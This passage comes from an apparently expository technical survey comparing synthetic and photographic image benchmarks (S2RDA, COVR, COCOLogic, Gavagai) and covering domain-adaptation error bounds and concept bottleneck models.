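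A network trained on the renderings recognised 51.9% of the photographs in the 49-class part and 22.0% in the 39-class part. Tang and Jia also tried five methods that adjust the network with unlabelled photographs, and the best results were 61.5% and 27.1%. The 39-class part was much harder despite having fewer classes, which Tang and Jia attribute to the complex contexts in MetaShift. Another possible reason is that the network was pretrained on ImageNet photographs, and some photographs in the 49-class part come from ImageNet's validation set.

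Tang and Jia avoided that complication in a smaller experiment, training a network from scratch on renderings of ten classes. It recognised 96.3% of new renderings but 42.8% of photographs of the same classes. Matching the images by class name does not show how much of this 53.5-point gap comes from how they look and how much from what they depict.

### Questions and rules from photograph annotations

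Many photograph collections record more than one object per picture, so researchers can match synthetic images to photographs by the reasoning that questions require as well as by object names. CLEVR's questions come from the list of objects that the rendering program placed. A program can generate questions about a photograph in the same way if people have listed its objects by hand.

*COVR* (Bogin, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) generates questions about photographs from scene graphs, which list the objects in a photograph with their properties and relations. A program extracts a fragment from one photograph's graph, such as "a man is catching a frisbee and wearing jeans". It then looks for other photographs whose graphs differ from this fragment in one or two places, for example a woman catching a frisbee in jeans. It fills one of 15 question templates and computes the answer from the graphs.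 A question can ask for a count, a comparison or whether something is true of all objects of a kind, and it can refer to up to five photographs.

The similar photographs prevent a model from ignoring part of the question. If only one man appears in the whole set, a model can answer a question about "the man catching a frisbee" without checking for the frisbee. When Bogin and colleagues trained a model with random photographs in place of the similar ones, its accuracy on the normal test fell from 67.6% to 56.9%.

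COVR keeps the forms of reasoning found in synthetic tests, such as counting and comparing, but changes the objects, properties and relations. A model may do worse on COVR than on CLEVR because it has trouble with objects that CLEVR lacks, such as corkscrews and surfboards, so the difference in scores does not isolate the effect of image type.

COCOLogic fixes the rules as well. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) introduced it as a set of MS-COCO photographs in ten classes, each with a logical rule about which objects are present. A program checks the rules against MS-COCO's human annotations. Four of the ten are enough to show how it works:

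| Class | Rule | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Transport | A person, and either a bicycle or a car but not both | 279 |
| Odd Ride Out | Exactly one of bicycle, motorcycle, car and bus | 3,570 |
| Leash vs Licence | A dog or a car but not both | 4,188 |
| Occupied Interior | A couch or chair, and a person | 8,252 |

The first rule, written out, is

person AND (bicycle XOR car)

where XOR means that exactly one of the two is present. Take a photograph of a cyclist riding past a bus. It has a person and a bicycle but no car, so the rule holds. There are two kinds of vehicle, so "Odd Ride Out" fails. With no dog, car, couch or chair in the picture, the other two rules fail as well, and so do the six that the table leaves out. The photograph goes into "Personal Transport".

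Without the bus, the photograph would still satisfy the rule for "Personal Transport", but it would also satisfy "Odd Ride Out" because the bicycle would be the only vehicle. The ten classes are mutually exclusive, and the program discards any photograph that does not satisfy exactly one rule. "Personal Transport" therefore contains no ordinary pictures of cyclists, even though they seem to fit the class. Every photograph in it must also show a motorcycle or a bus.

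The selection also links cars to dogs. A photograph in which a car is the only one of the four vehicles satisfies "Odd Ride Out". If it has no dog, it also satisfies "Leash vs Licence", so the selection excludes it. As a result, a car without another vehicle always appears with a dog in COCOLogic. A model trained on COCOLogic could learn this pattern, which doesn't hold on real streets.

COCOLogic supplies the photographs for a matched set, but someone would still have to render synthetic images of people, bicycles and buses that satisfy the same ten rules. The two sets of images would then share concepts and rules, but could still differ in layout, background and how often each combination of objects appears.

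The photographs are useful on their own for testing concept bottleneck models. In *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks*, a standard model, which extracts concepts from the whole image, scored 58.8%, while a version that also extracts them from crops of single objects scored 68.8%. Giving the standard model more active concepts without the crops raised its score only to 60.0%. These scores should be compared with a suitable baseline, because "Occupied Interior" makes up about a third of the photographs.

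### What the hard negatives exposed

A model can do well on COCOLogic without learning its rules. In *COCOLogic-V2*, Steinmann, Wüst and colleagues (2026) say that a bowl alone is enough to identify the class defined by a bowl together with an animal. This is slightly overstated, since an image of a person eating from a bowl at a table with chairs belongs in "Occupied Interior". But the animal adds little information when few other classes contain bowls.

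In their new version, a photograph can satisfy several rules at once, so the lone cyclist is included again. The dataset has ten rules, some of them new, and contains 25,000 training photographs and 3,500 test photographs. The main addition is hard negatives, which are photographs that only just break a rule.

The program builds hard negatives by first listing every way to satisfy the rule. "Personal Transport" is satisfied by a person with a bicycle and no car, or a person with a car and no bicycle. The program then changes one condition at a time, which gives a bicycle with nobody near it, a person with neither vehicle and a person with both. For rules about numbers, it changes the count. The remaining negatives are easy ones, such as a plate of food for a rule about traffic.

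The table gives some of the results. Balanced accuracy is the average of two accuracies, one on photographs that satisfy a rule and one on photographs that do not. The first two rows use MS-COCO's annotations instead of a concept detector.

| Source of concepts and final step | Balanced accuracy | Rule satisfied | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotations, small neural network | 99.6% | 99.6% | 94.3% |
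| Annotations, linear layer | 94.0% | 96.0% | 44.1% |
| Mask R-CNN object detector, small neural network | 92.1% | 92.9% | 48.5% |
| Ordinary image classifier, no concepts | 86.8% | 86.5% | 40.5% |
| CLIP, small neural network | 86.5% | 92.2% | 27.1% |

Every model that works directly from the photographs scores above 80% overall but below 50% on the hard negatives, so it wrongly classifies most photographs that just miss the rule as matching it. Steinmann and colleagues conclude that the models detect whether the relevant kinds of object are present but do not account for how the rule combines them.

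The second row shows that perception is only part of the problem. A linear layer gives each concept a weight and outputs "yes" if the total reaches a threshold. Suppose a person is present and the vehicles present must contribute at least t to reach the threshold. A bicycle alone should be enough, so its weight is at least t, and so is the car's. A person with neither vehicle should fail, so t is above zero. A bicycle and a car together therefore contribute at least 2t, which is more than t, so the layer outputs "yes" for the combination that the rule forbids, even if the concepts are perfect. A small neural network can represent the rule and gets 94.3% of the hard negatives right with the annotations, but its accuracy falls by about half when the concepts come from a detector.

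Hard negatives matter for any comparison of image types. With only easy negatives, a model that just looks for people and vehicles could score equally well on renderings and photographs, so the lack of a drop would not show that it had learned the rule on either. Hard negatives do not expose every shortcut, however. Steinmann and colleagues note that a model could still recognise their "Surf Trip" class, which requires as many people as surfboards, from the water in the image.

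### The same kind of rule on rendered solids

Wüst and colleagues tested Vision-Language Programs, which combine a vision-language model with a program search, on COCOLogic and CLEVR-Hans3. CLEVR-Hans3 is a variant of CLEVR whose three classes have more complex rules, such as "a small metal cube and a small metal sphere". In each task, the system is given ten pictures that satisfy a rule and ten that do not, then sorts new ones. The table compares the scores of the same models with and without the search, where guessing would score 50%.

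| | COCOLogic, model alone | COCOLogic, with search | CLEVR-Hans3, model alone | CLEVR-Hans3, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 8B | 71.5% | 81.0% | 48.3% | 74.4% |
| InternVL3 14B | 78.4% | 76.7% | 48.3% | 73.3% |
| Kimi-VL | 77.9% | 70.1% | 50.0% | 76.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 73.2% | 80.5% | 46.1% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 73.9% | 79.1% | 50.0% | 66.1% |

Without the search, the models score far above chance on the photographs but no better than chance on the renderings. With the search, two of the five do better on the renderings. GPT-5, a stronger model from 2025, scored 78.5% on COCOLogic and 65.0% on CLEVR-Hans3 when it reasoned at length without the search.

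Wüst and colleagues suggest that rendered scenes are less familiar to these models. That may be part of the explanation, but the rules also differ. Both datasets use rules that combine conditions logically. COCOLogic's conditions concern which kinds of object are present, such as a dog or a car, while those in CLEVR-Hans3 concern properties that must belong to the same object. A scene with a small cube and a large metal sphere fits the words "small", "metal", "cube" and "sphere" but still breaks the rule, because the properties are not combined in the right objects. No COCOLogic rule mentions size or material, and no CLEVR scene contains a dog. The two datasets therefore have no rules in common, unlike the paired driving datasets, whose rendered and photographed scenes share concepts.

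Much of the difficulty came from object size, which the InternVL3 models rarely mentioned when they listed the objects. When Wüst and colleagues asked directly about each object's relative size, one of these models reached 96% on CLEVR-Hans3, although the images were no less synthetic. With only three tasks, each one also strongly affects the average.

A program can also fit twenty examples with an accidental shortcut. In one CLEVR-Hans3 task, Qwen3-VL's program used a rule about red objects and gold cylinders that happened to fit 19 of the 20 pictures. Removing "red" and "gold" from the available words raised the model's accuracy by 13.3 points. COCOLogic's negative examples came from its other nine classes and were not chosen to be near misses, so the scores of around 80% do not show that the programs contained the exact rules.

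### Copies generated from captions

A third route is to make a synthetic copy of a photograph. A vision-language model writes a caption for the photograph, and an image generator turns the caption into a new picture. Researchers have made 32,200 generated copies of ImageNet photographs. Unlike images matched only by category, each copy has its own original, so a researcher can count how often a model gets the photograph right and the copy wrong, and how often the reverse happens, instead of comparing two averages.

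When an image is generated from a photograph's caption, only what the caption mentions stays fixed. A photograph might show a brown dog asleep under a table, with half a bicycle visible behind it. If the caption is "a dog sleeping under a table", the generated copy may leave out the bicycle and show a white dog in the middle of the frame. The two pictures still match for a task about dogs, but under a rule that requires exactly one of dog and bicycle, the original fails and the copy passes. The copy therefore needs its own label, and someone has to check it.

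A longer caption specifies more of the photograph's content, but it gives the captioner and the generator more chances to make mistakes. The captioner may describe something that is not there, and the generator may omit a detail. Small background objects are the most likely to be left out, so copies tend to be less cluttered than the originals. A model tested on both could then do better on the copies because they contain fewer objects, even if their texture and lighting were indistinguishable from a photograph's.

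Captions also let researchers change concepts on purpose. Replacing one word in a caption can produce the blue cube or red ball that the photographs lack. SUB, a set of generated bird images with one attribute exchanged, follows this idea. Such images are useful for finding shortcuts, but they no longer have matching photographs.

A caption method also needs a review of the kind that Bongard-RWR+ had, or unfaithful pictures will stay in the synthetic half.

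### Parallel sets for one task

Researchers can also keep the task fixed and build separate synthetic and photographic versions of it, as Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima did in *What Makes a Gavagai?* (November 2026). The title refers to a puzzle by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which someone who hears "gavagai" while a rabbit runs past cannot tell which aspect of the scene the word refers to. In their task, a vision-language model sees one example of an unknown concept and a few counterexamples, then judges new pictures.

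The synthetic version combines animal shapes with textures and patterns. The researchers gave an image generator one picture of the animal and another of the surface, then checked by hand that each result had the right shape, texture and pattern. Of 1,600 generated images, 1,103 passed. The 31% failure rate is close to that of Bongard-RWR+, although the concepts and the generator were different. The counterexamples rule out two of the three attributes. If they share the example's texture and pattern, for instance, the concept must be its shape.

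The photographic version has 297 recently described species, which are unlikely to be in the models' training data. The counterexamples are related organisms, from as distant as the same phylum to as close as the same genus. In this version, nobody knows in advance which attribute defines the concept, and the counterexamples may leave more than one possible.

The table compares balanced accuracy under the same minimal instructions. DINOv2, a vision network without language, classifies a new picture only by its similarity to the examples.

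| | Generated images | Photographs, all relationships | Photographs, same genus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 71.4% | 86.2% | 75.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 74.8% | 85.2% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 55.1% | 85.4% | 72.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.5% | 83.4% | 72.3% |
| DINOv2 | 60.8% | 75.5% | 63.9% |

The photographs seem easier than the generated images here, the opposite of the result on SalBench. But the gap depends on the counterexamples. For the two commercial models, it shrinks from 10–15 points to less than 5 when the counterexamples come from the same genus. DINOv2, which cannot reason about attributes, also does better on the photographs. Butterflies and crabs belong to the same phylum but look very different, so overall similarity is often enough to tell such organisms apart. In the generated images, the counterexamples are designed to resemble the example.

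The photographs of the new species come from the articles that announce them, while those of related organisms come from iNaturalist, a website where people post wildlife observations. The article photographs may more often show a plain background or a preserved specimen. A model could then partly sort the photographs by source, even within a genus.

The instructions affect accuracy about as much as the images do. When Ogata and colleagues told the models that a single shape, texture or pattern defined the concept, GPT-6.1 Terra rose to 88.6% on the generated images and Gemini 4 Argon to 90.4%. The models had no such hint for the photographs, so comparing the two sets of scores would make the generated images seem easier.

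### Errors that matching introduces

Matching synthetic images to photographs by label depends on the labels being correct. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) decided against including MetaShift in *SWORDBENCH*, a benchmark on removing concepts from the internal activations of vision models, because of "frequent label conflicts". The photographs in the 39-class part of S2RDA also come from MetaShift, so some of the apparent errors behind the 27.1% there may be correct answers to wrongly labelled photographs. The rendering program labels the synthetic images from the objects it places in them, so these labelling errors affect only the photographs and make the gap look larger than it is.

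Wrong labels can also favour one method over another. Wüst and colleagues found numerous annotation errors in Bongard-OpenWorld, the only dataset on which the program search did not give the best overall result. A vision-language model that answers directly tends to state a loose rule that tolerates a mislabelled example. The program search looks for a rule that fits every example, including the mislabelled one, and then fails on new pictures.

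A different problem is that annotators miss some objects. If a rule requires a dog and the annotator missed it, the program only loses a usable photograph. But if a rule excludes people, a missed person in the background puts a wrong photograph into the class. Rules with "no", "exactly" or "either but not both" can all admit wrong photographs this way, and they make up most of COCOLogic.

Bogin and colleagues took several steps against it. They trained one model to recognise descriptions that overlap, because a woman "using" a phone may well be "holding" it too. They used another to detect objects missing from the scene graphs, such as the other people in a crowd where only a few had been marked. People then checked all the development and test questions and still rejected 17% of them. They did not check the training questions.

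Cleaning up the labels tends to favour easy pictures. For a small version of COCOLogic-V2 with 24 training photographs per rule, Steinmann and colleagues hand-picked photographs in which the relevant objects were clearly visible and the annotations correct. Such photographs resemble CLEVR scenes, where the software keeps every object in view, more than the average MS-COCO photograph does. A comparison based on them would therefore understate the loss on everyday pictures. They are still not trivial, since the search of Wüst and colleagues reached 72.3% on them with concepts from a 2026 open model and 89.2% with the annotations. Claude Opus 4.7, without the search, scored highest of the three commercial models at 75.5%.

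Finally, every filter changes which concepts occur together. COCOLogic's cars and dogs are an extreme case, but COCOLogic-V2 also collects up to 1,000 photographs for each way of satisfying a rule and tries to find at least 500 for each kind of near miss, however rare these are in MS-COCO. This is deliberate and useful for testing the rules, but a rendered counterpart should then copy the proportions in the selected photographs rather than those in the full collection. Otherwise, the selection would reintroduce a proportion shift between the rendered images and the photographs.

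The table sets the routes side by side, with the search for photographs behind Bongard-RWR as a reference.

| Route | Example | The same in both halves | Still different | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs found for each rule | Bongard-RWR | The rule | How clearly the picture shows it, and everything else in the scene | Concept hard to see in the photograph |
| Shared categories | S2RDA | Name of the main object | Type of object, surroundings, class proportions | Wrong or conflicting labels |
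| Question forms from annotations | COVR, beside CLEVR | Forms of reasoning | Objects, properties and relations | Objects present but not annotated |
| Logical rules over annotations | COCOLogic, with scenes rendered to the same rules | Concepts and rules | Layout, background, proportions unless copied | Changed co-occurrence of concepts |
| Copies from captions | Generated ImageNet copies | What the caption mentions | What it leaves out | Lost background objects, unfaithful copies |
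| Parallel sets for one task | Gavagai datasets | Format of the task | Concepts and difficulty of the counterexamples | A difference in difficulty mistaken for one in image type |

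## What accuracy on synthetic images guarantees about photographs

A matched set shows how much accuracy a model loses on photographs, but someone has to build and label it first. Learning theorists study how badly a classifier that did well on synthetic images could still do on photographs when nobody has labelled any. Most of their results concern a choice between two labels, such as "cat" and "bear".

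### The classical bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the bound on which much of the later work builds. They call the training data the source and the data of later use the target. With synthetic images as the source and photographs as the target, every classifier in a chosen family satisfies

error on photographs ≤ error on synthetic images + ½ d + λ

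plus a sampling term that shrinks as the number of unlabelled images grows.

The divergence d does not depend on labels. Any two classifiers from the family disagree on some fraction of the synthetic images and some fraction of the photographs, and ½ d is the largest difference between these two fractions over all pairs. If some pair disagrees on 5% of the synthetic images and 60% of the photographs, then ½ d is at least 0.55.

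The last term, λ, is the combined error of the best joint classifier, the one in the family with the smallest sum of errors on synthetic images and photographs. If λ is large, no classifier in the family does well on both, so success on synthetic images is no reason to expect success on photographs.

The proof takes three steps. Call the trained classifier h and the best joint classifier h*.

1. On photographs, h is wrong at most as often as h* is wrong plus as often as the two disagree.
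2. They disagree on photographs at most ½ d more often than on synthetic images.
3. On synthetic images, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement is at most the sum of their errors there.

The error of h on photographs is at most the sum of its error on synthetic images, ½ d, and λ, where λ is the sum of the errors of h* on synthetic images and on photographs. If the synthetic error of h is 0.02, ½ d is 0.10 and λ is 0.03, the error on photographs is at most 0.15, or 15%.

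In practice, the bound is rarely this informative. Ben-David and colleagues estimate the divergence by training a classifier to tell the two kinds of data apart. If the classifier is right on 99% of the photographs and 99% of the synthetic images, ½ d is at least 0.98, and the bound allows almost any error. Their experiment used product reviews, with clothing reviews as the target. When the training reviews were about books or DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well above one half, the error rate of random guessing. The estimate was still useful for comparison, since training on more distant products led to higher errors on clothing.

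Estimating λ requires labels for the target. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate it would not need to rely on the source.

### Labels that follow the same rule

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows why λ matters with an example that uses numbers instead of images. The source numbers lie between −1 and 0 and have the label 1 if they are above −½. The target numbers lie between 1 and 2 and have the label 1 if they are below 1½. The rest have the label 0. The rule "1 if the number is between −½ and 1½" is right on both sets, so λ is zero.

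Adding 1 to every source number and subtracting 1 from every target number makes both sets fill the interval from 0 to 1. No classifier can then tell the sets apart, but their labels are opposite at every point. Any classifier's source and target error rates therefore add up to 100%, so one that is perfect on the source is always wrong on the target. The transformation reduces the divergence to zero but raises λ to 1.

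The same thing can happen with methods that train a network to produce similar internal features for renderings and photographs. The two sets of features may match overall while the features of cats in one set match those of bears in the other.

*When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) excludes such conflicts by assuming that an image has the same label probabilities whether it comes from a camera or a generator. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that this assumption does not guarantee successful transfer unless the two distributions are also similar and some classifier in the family does well on both.

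The assumption fails when photographs are labelled incorrectly. If annotators mistakenly reverse the labels of 5% of the photographs in a dog-recognition test, a classifier that recognises dogs perfectly will have a measured error of 5%, and better renderings could not remove it.

### When synthetic images cover the photographs

Under the shared-label assumption, the guarantee for photographs depends on coverage, the share of real images that lie where the synthetic distribution has nonzero probability. A photograph is covered if the generator could produce images like it, even if that exact picture is not in the synthetic set.

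Accuracy on synthetic images guarantees less about photographs when some images are much more common among photographs than among synthetic images. The density ratio at an image is its probability density among photographs divided by its density among synthetic images. If this ratio never exceeds 5, any set of images is at most five times as common among photographs as among synthetic images. A classifier with a 1% error rate on synthetic images then has an error rate of at most 5% on photographs, provided the labels are free of noise.

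Odunlami and colleagues prove that learning rates carry over in this case. Their measure is the excess error, which is the error beyond that of the best possible classifier. For training and testing on the same distribution, they bound it by a constant times

√(a + b/√n)

where n is the number of training images, a measures how far the model family falls short of the true label probabilities, and b depends on the size of the family and the required confidence. With full coverage and a bounded density ratio, the same expression bounds the excess error on photographs, with a larger constant. If a is zero, halving the bound takes 16 times as many images.

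The guarantee weakens if the density ratio has no upper limit and only the average of its square is finite. Halving the bound on the error then takes 256 times as many images, though the actual error may fall faster.

The results of a small experiment are consistent with the theory. Odunlami and colleagues trained 100 small networks on "real" points, which lay on a ring, and 100 on "synthetic" points, which lay on a disc containing the ring. The two groups learned at similar rates, but the networks trained on the disc varied much more when the training set was small, because few of the disc's points fell on the ring. The researchers therefore advise using a far larger training set when the images are synthetic than when they are photographs.

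Full coverage is hard to establish for images. Some generators, including the older generative adversarial networks, turn a short list of random numbers into a picture, so they can produce only a small fraction of all possible images. The same is true of a program that renders a scene from a few object positions and lamp settings. Diffusion models may give every image some probability, but Odunlami and colleagues note that nobody can verify this in realistic settings.

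### Photographs outside the synthetic distribution

Suppose that 20% of photographs lie where the synthetic distribution puts no probability, and that labels are free of noise. A classifier makes no errors on synthetic images. It then makes none on the covered photographs either, apart from cases with zero probability. On the other 20%, its synthetic accuracy implies nothing. For 1,000 photographs, of which 200 are uncovered, the possibilities include these:

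| Answers on the 200 uncovered photographs | Synthetic error | Error on all photographs |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 0% | 0% |
| Random guesses | 0% | About 10% |
| All wrong | 0% | 20% |

Testing on more synthetic images cannot narrow this range. The classifiers in the three rows differ only on images that the generator never produces, so they would all get the same score on a synthetic test set of any size.

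Odunlami and colleagues prove the general version by constructing a classifier that gives the best answer wherever the synthetic distribution has nonzero probability and the opposite answer everywhere else. If a model family is flexible enough to approximate this classifier, it contains a model that is nearly optimal on synthetic images and nearly as wrong as possible on photographs the synthetic distribution doesn't cover. If it covers no photographs and the labels are noise-free, the model's error on photographs can approach 100%.

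The colour rule for cubes and balls can reach the limit in the 20% example. Suppose that every rendering shows a red cube or a blue ball, and that photographs of toys look the same, except that 10% show red balls and 10% show blue cubes. The rule classifies every rendering correctly and gets exactly the 20% of photographs that the renderings don't cover wrong. Adding red balls and blue cubes to the training set would change this, but making the renderings more realistic would not.

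Many bounds use the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average change to the images of one set that would turn it into the other. A small Wasserstein distance does not guarantee coverage. If we copy every photograph and then make the brightness of the first pixel even in the photograph and odd in the copy, the two sets look identical and are very close in Wasserstein distance, but no image belongs to both. A classifier that checks this one pixel can answer correctly on every copy and wrongly on every photograph. Finer brightness steps could make the distance arbitrarily small.

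### Limiting how quickly the answer can change

In the pixel example, an invisible difference between images reverses the classifier's answer. A Lipschitz condition forbids such abrupt changes by limiting how fast a function's output can change as its input changes.

Suppose a classifier computes a score for each image and answers "cat" when the score is positive. If a generated image has a score of 3, and the score can change by at most 0.5 per unit of distance between images, the answer stays "cat" for every image less than 6 units away. The true label also has to be stable, so Odunlami and colleagues apply the same condition to the true log-odds, which are positive when "cat" is the more likely label. If the log-odds are 2 at the generated image and change by at most 1 per unit, "cat" remains the more likely label for every image less than 2 units away. Both conditions hold within this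 smaller distance, so the classifier gives the best answer for every photograph less than 2 units from the generated image.

Every correctly classified synthetic image has a radius of this kind. The excess error on photographs is at most the share of photographs that lie outside every such radius. This holds even if no image appears in both sets.

The condition is hard for real networks to meet. If a network's score can change very quickly, its radii are tiny and the bound again allows almost any error. Applying the bound also requires knowing how quickly the true label probabilities change, which cannot be determined from synthetic accuracy. The theorem assumes that no label is certain, so it does not strictly apply to the noise-free example above.

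With these limits in place, the Wasserstein distance becomes informative. In a second bound, Odunlami and colleagues add a term under the square root, equal to the distance multiplied by a constant that grows with the permitted rates of change. A stricter limit on the network reduces this term but may prevent the network from fitting the true labels.

Other work considers training sets that contain some photographs. *Beyond Real Data* (Shidani, Farghly et al., 2025) also restricts how fast the model can change and uses the Wasserstein distance to derive the best ratio of synthetic to real data. Test error should fall as synthetic data is added to a small real set, then rise once there is too much. *Provably Improving Generalization of Few-Shot Models with Synthetic Data* (Nguyen, Nguyen-Tri et al., 2025) derives a bound that favours generated samples close to the real ones and models whose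 predictions stay stable around both. The bound can be loose when there is only one real sample.

A few thousand labelled target examples can make the source data unnecessary. For product reviews, Ben-David and colleagues calculated a threshold of about 3,130 labelled target reviews. Above that threshold, their bound is lowest when training uses only target reviews, however many source reviews are available. The threshold for images would depend on the model family and the divergence between the source and target distributions.

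### Big cats, bears and their copies

Odunlami and colleagues tested their theory on 10,400 ImageNet photographs, 1,300 for each of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B captioned the photographs, and FLUX.2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image each generated a synthetic copy of every photograph from its caption. HunyuanImage 3.0, which needs far more computation, made only 1,000 copies, for a total of 32,200 synthetic images. The two-way task is apparently to tell cats from bears.

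Odunlami and colleagues first trained a network to distinguish photographs from generated copies. It used V-JEPA, a vision network whose training data did not include ImageNet, and it classified almost every image correctly. A perfect separator exists exactly when two distributions do not overlap, so the researchers take this result as evidence that most photographs lie outside the distribution of generated images.

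The evidence is suggestive, but the network may have relied on something trivial, such as a difference in file compression. That difference could be enough to separate the sets, and saving all the images in the same way might remove it.

Near-perfect separation is also compatible with full coverage. Suppose that 1% of a generator's images are indistinguishable from photographs and cover every kind of photograph in the right proportions. The density ratio of photographs to generated images is then 100 on that 1%, and a separator can be right on every photograph and 99% of the generated images. This coverage offers little protection, because a classifier that fails only on that 1% has an error of 1% on synthetic images and 100% on photographs.

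The researchers deliberately built a bad classifier by training it on correctly labelled generated copies and on photographs with reversed labels. Its error was 0.5% on the copies and 99.25% on the photographs. Someone who chose between models using generated images alone could easily have picked this one. If the generated distribution covered the photographs, the density ratio would have to reach about 200 to allow both error rates.

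This classifier learned its wrong answers from photographs, which are not used when training on synthetic images. Odunlami and colleagues write that such a network would almost certainly never arise in normal training. The experiment therefore confirms that a very bad solution exists, but not how often training produces one.

To study ordinary training, 90 networks from 14 families, including convolutional networks, transformers and simpler designs, were trained on generated images alone, with varied depth, width and other settings. For each generator, networks with lower error on new generated images also tended to have lower error on photographs. The squared correlation, r², reached 0.92 for Qwen-Image, so a linear fit based on synthetic error accounted for 92% of the variation in error on photographs.

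A high r² means that the networks keep roughly the same order and relative spacing on copies and photographs, but it doesn't measure the gap between the two error rates. If every network's error were 30 points higher on photographs than on copies, r² would be exactly 1. The 90 networks also included some very different designs, and a wide spread in quality tends to raise the correlation. The correlation may be weaker among the few best networks, which are the ones a developer has to choose between.

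Using captions probably helped too. If most bears stood in water and few cats did, many copies would repeat this pattern, and a network that used water to identify bears would do well on both sets. The paper also mentions no human check that each copy still shows the right animal. Any copy that shows the wrong animal would break the shared-label assumption and distort the error measured on the synthetic images.

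### Why ordinary training avoids the worst case

To be right on copies and wrong on photographs, a classifier has to recognise cats and bears, detect whether the image came from a camera, and reverse its answer if it did. Training on synthetic images neither rewards nor penalises the last two steps, because they don't change the network's answers on those images. The network avoids this solution because of its inductive bias, the tendency of its architecture, starting weights and training method to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

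Inductive bias can help only if the rule it favours also works on photographs. Odunlami and colleagues illustrate this with discs of points that a straight line divides into two classes. They started with identical real and synthetic discs and gradually moved the synthetic one. When they moved it along the line, both classes stayed in the training set, and the typical network still did much better than guessing on the real disc even after the discs no longer overlapped. When they moved it across the line, one class gradually disappeared from the training set, and the error jumped to the level of guessing. At one intermediate position, the best networks were still optimal and the worst did no better than guessing, although they differed only by chance in training.

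The favoured rule can also be a shortcut. In the toy example, a network that learns to rely on colour fails on the uncovered photographs even though nobody tried to mislead it. Experiments are needed to find out which cues networks learn. Odunlami and colleagues leave open why the typical case turns out well, which is part of the larger question of why neural networks generalise much better than worst-case theory predicts.

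Correlations like theirs are common between photograph collections. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on pairs of datasets. For 219 models tested on ImageNet and on ImageNet-V2, a newer test set collected in a similar way, r² was 0.996 after a standard rescaling of the accuracies. It was 0.975 for 39 models that estimated the pose of rendered objects before and after a change of lighting and texture. The classical bounds do not predict such strong linear correlations, because they allow accuracies to scatter widely when the distributions are far apart.

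Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, is one exception. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on images from hospitals in their training data ranged from about 50% to 95% accuracy on images from a new hospital. The hospitals differed mostly in staining and imaging methods, so this shift is more like a change of image type than of content.

An overall correlation can also hide failures on particular kinds of image. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for groups of images on which the correlation breaks down. They found groups, sometimes containing more than half of the test set, on which models with higher accuracy on the training distribution did worse. Because they deliberately searched for such groups, their results do not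 show how often these groups matter in practice. But the results do show that a strong overall correlation is compatible with a shortcut that lowers accuracy on many photographs.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* offers a related explanation in its abstract, which attributes the regular lines to test sets where harmful shortcuts still work. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can even make the correlation negative. A useful next test for the cats and bears would be photographs of the animals outside their usual surroundings.

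### A bound that excludes contrived classifiers

Any bound on the error on photographs requires some assumption, but it can be milder than full coverage. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) assumes in effect that the true labels are no worse for the classifier than the worst simple alternative labeling.

Their method trains a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the first on source images and disagree with it on target images. The critic has to be linear in the first network's features or outputs, which rules out many contrived solutions. It needs unlabelled photographs but no labels for them. The bound on photographs is

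synthetic error + (disagreement on photographs − disagreement on synthetic images) + sampling term

Suppose the first classifier misclassifies 3% of the synthetic images, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of those images and 27% of the photographs. With 5,000 images of each kind and 95% confidence, the sampling term is about 4 points, so the error on photographs is at most about 3 + (27 − 2) + 4 = 32%.

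The classical bound becomes useless whenever some classifier in the family perfectly separates synthetic images from photographs. Rosenfeld and Garg's bound can still be useful in that case, because the critic must also produce a plausible alternative labelling. In their tests on a wide range of image benchmarks, the bound almost always held, even when accuracy fell by as much as 70%.

The weak point is the search for the critic, because the calculated bound may be too low if training misses the critic with the largest disagreement. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that Rosenfeld and Garg's training objective can lead to the wrong critic even with unlimited data. Their replacement objective found a larger disagreement in almost 80% of the cases they tested, so some of the earlier bounds were too low.

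Testing on labelled photographs avoids the problem. If a finished classifier is wrong on 12% of 1,000 correctly labelled photographs, drawn at random from those it will be used on, its error rate on all such photographs is between about 8% and 16%, with at least 95% confidence. This calculation doesn't assume coverage, smoothness or a simple critic, but the developers must not have used the same photographs to train or select the classifier.

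## How misread concepts spoil the reasoning

Learning theory treats a classifier as a single function from images to labels, but concept bottleneck models and neuro-symbolic models combine a detector, which identifies concepts in an image, with a rule that derives the label from those concepts. A rule that is correct for synthetic images can be equally correct for photographs, but it gives wrong answers if the detector misidentifies the concepts in the photographs.

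### The detector and the rule

For an image x and a label y, a two-stage model computes

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) · p(c | x)

where the sum runs over every possible list of concepts c. The detector supplies p(c | x), the probability that the image shows the concepts on the list. The rule supplies p(y | c), the probability of the label given that list. For a logical rule, p(y | c) is always 0 or 1, so the probability of "yes" is the total probability of the lists that satisfy the rule.

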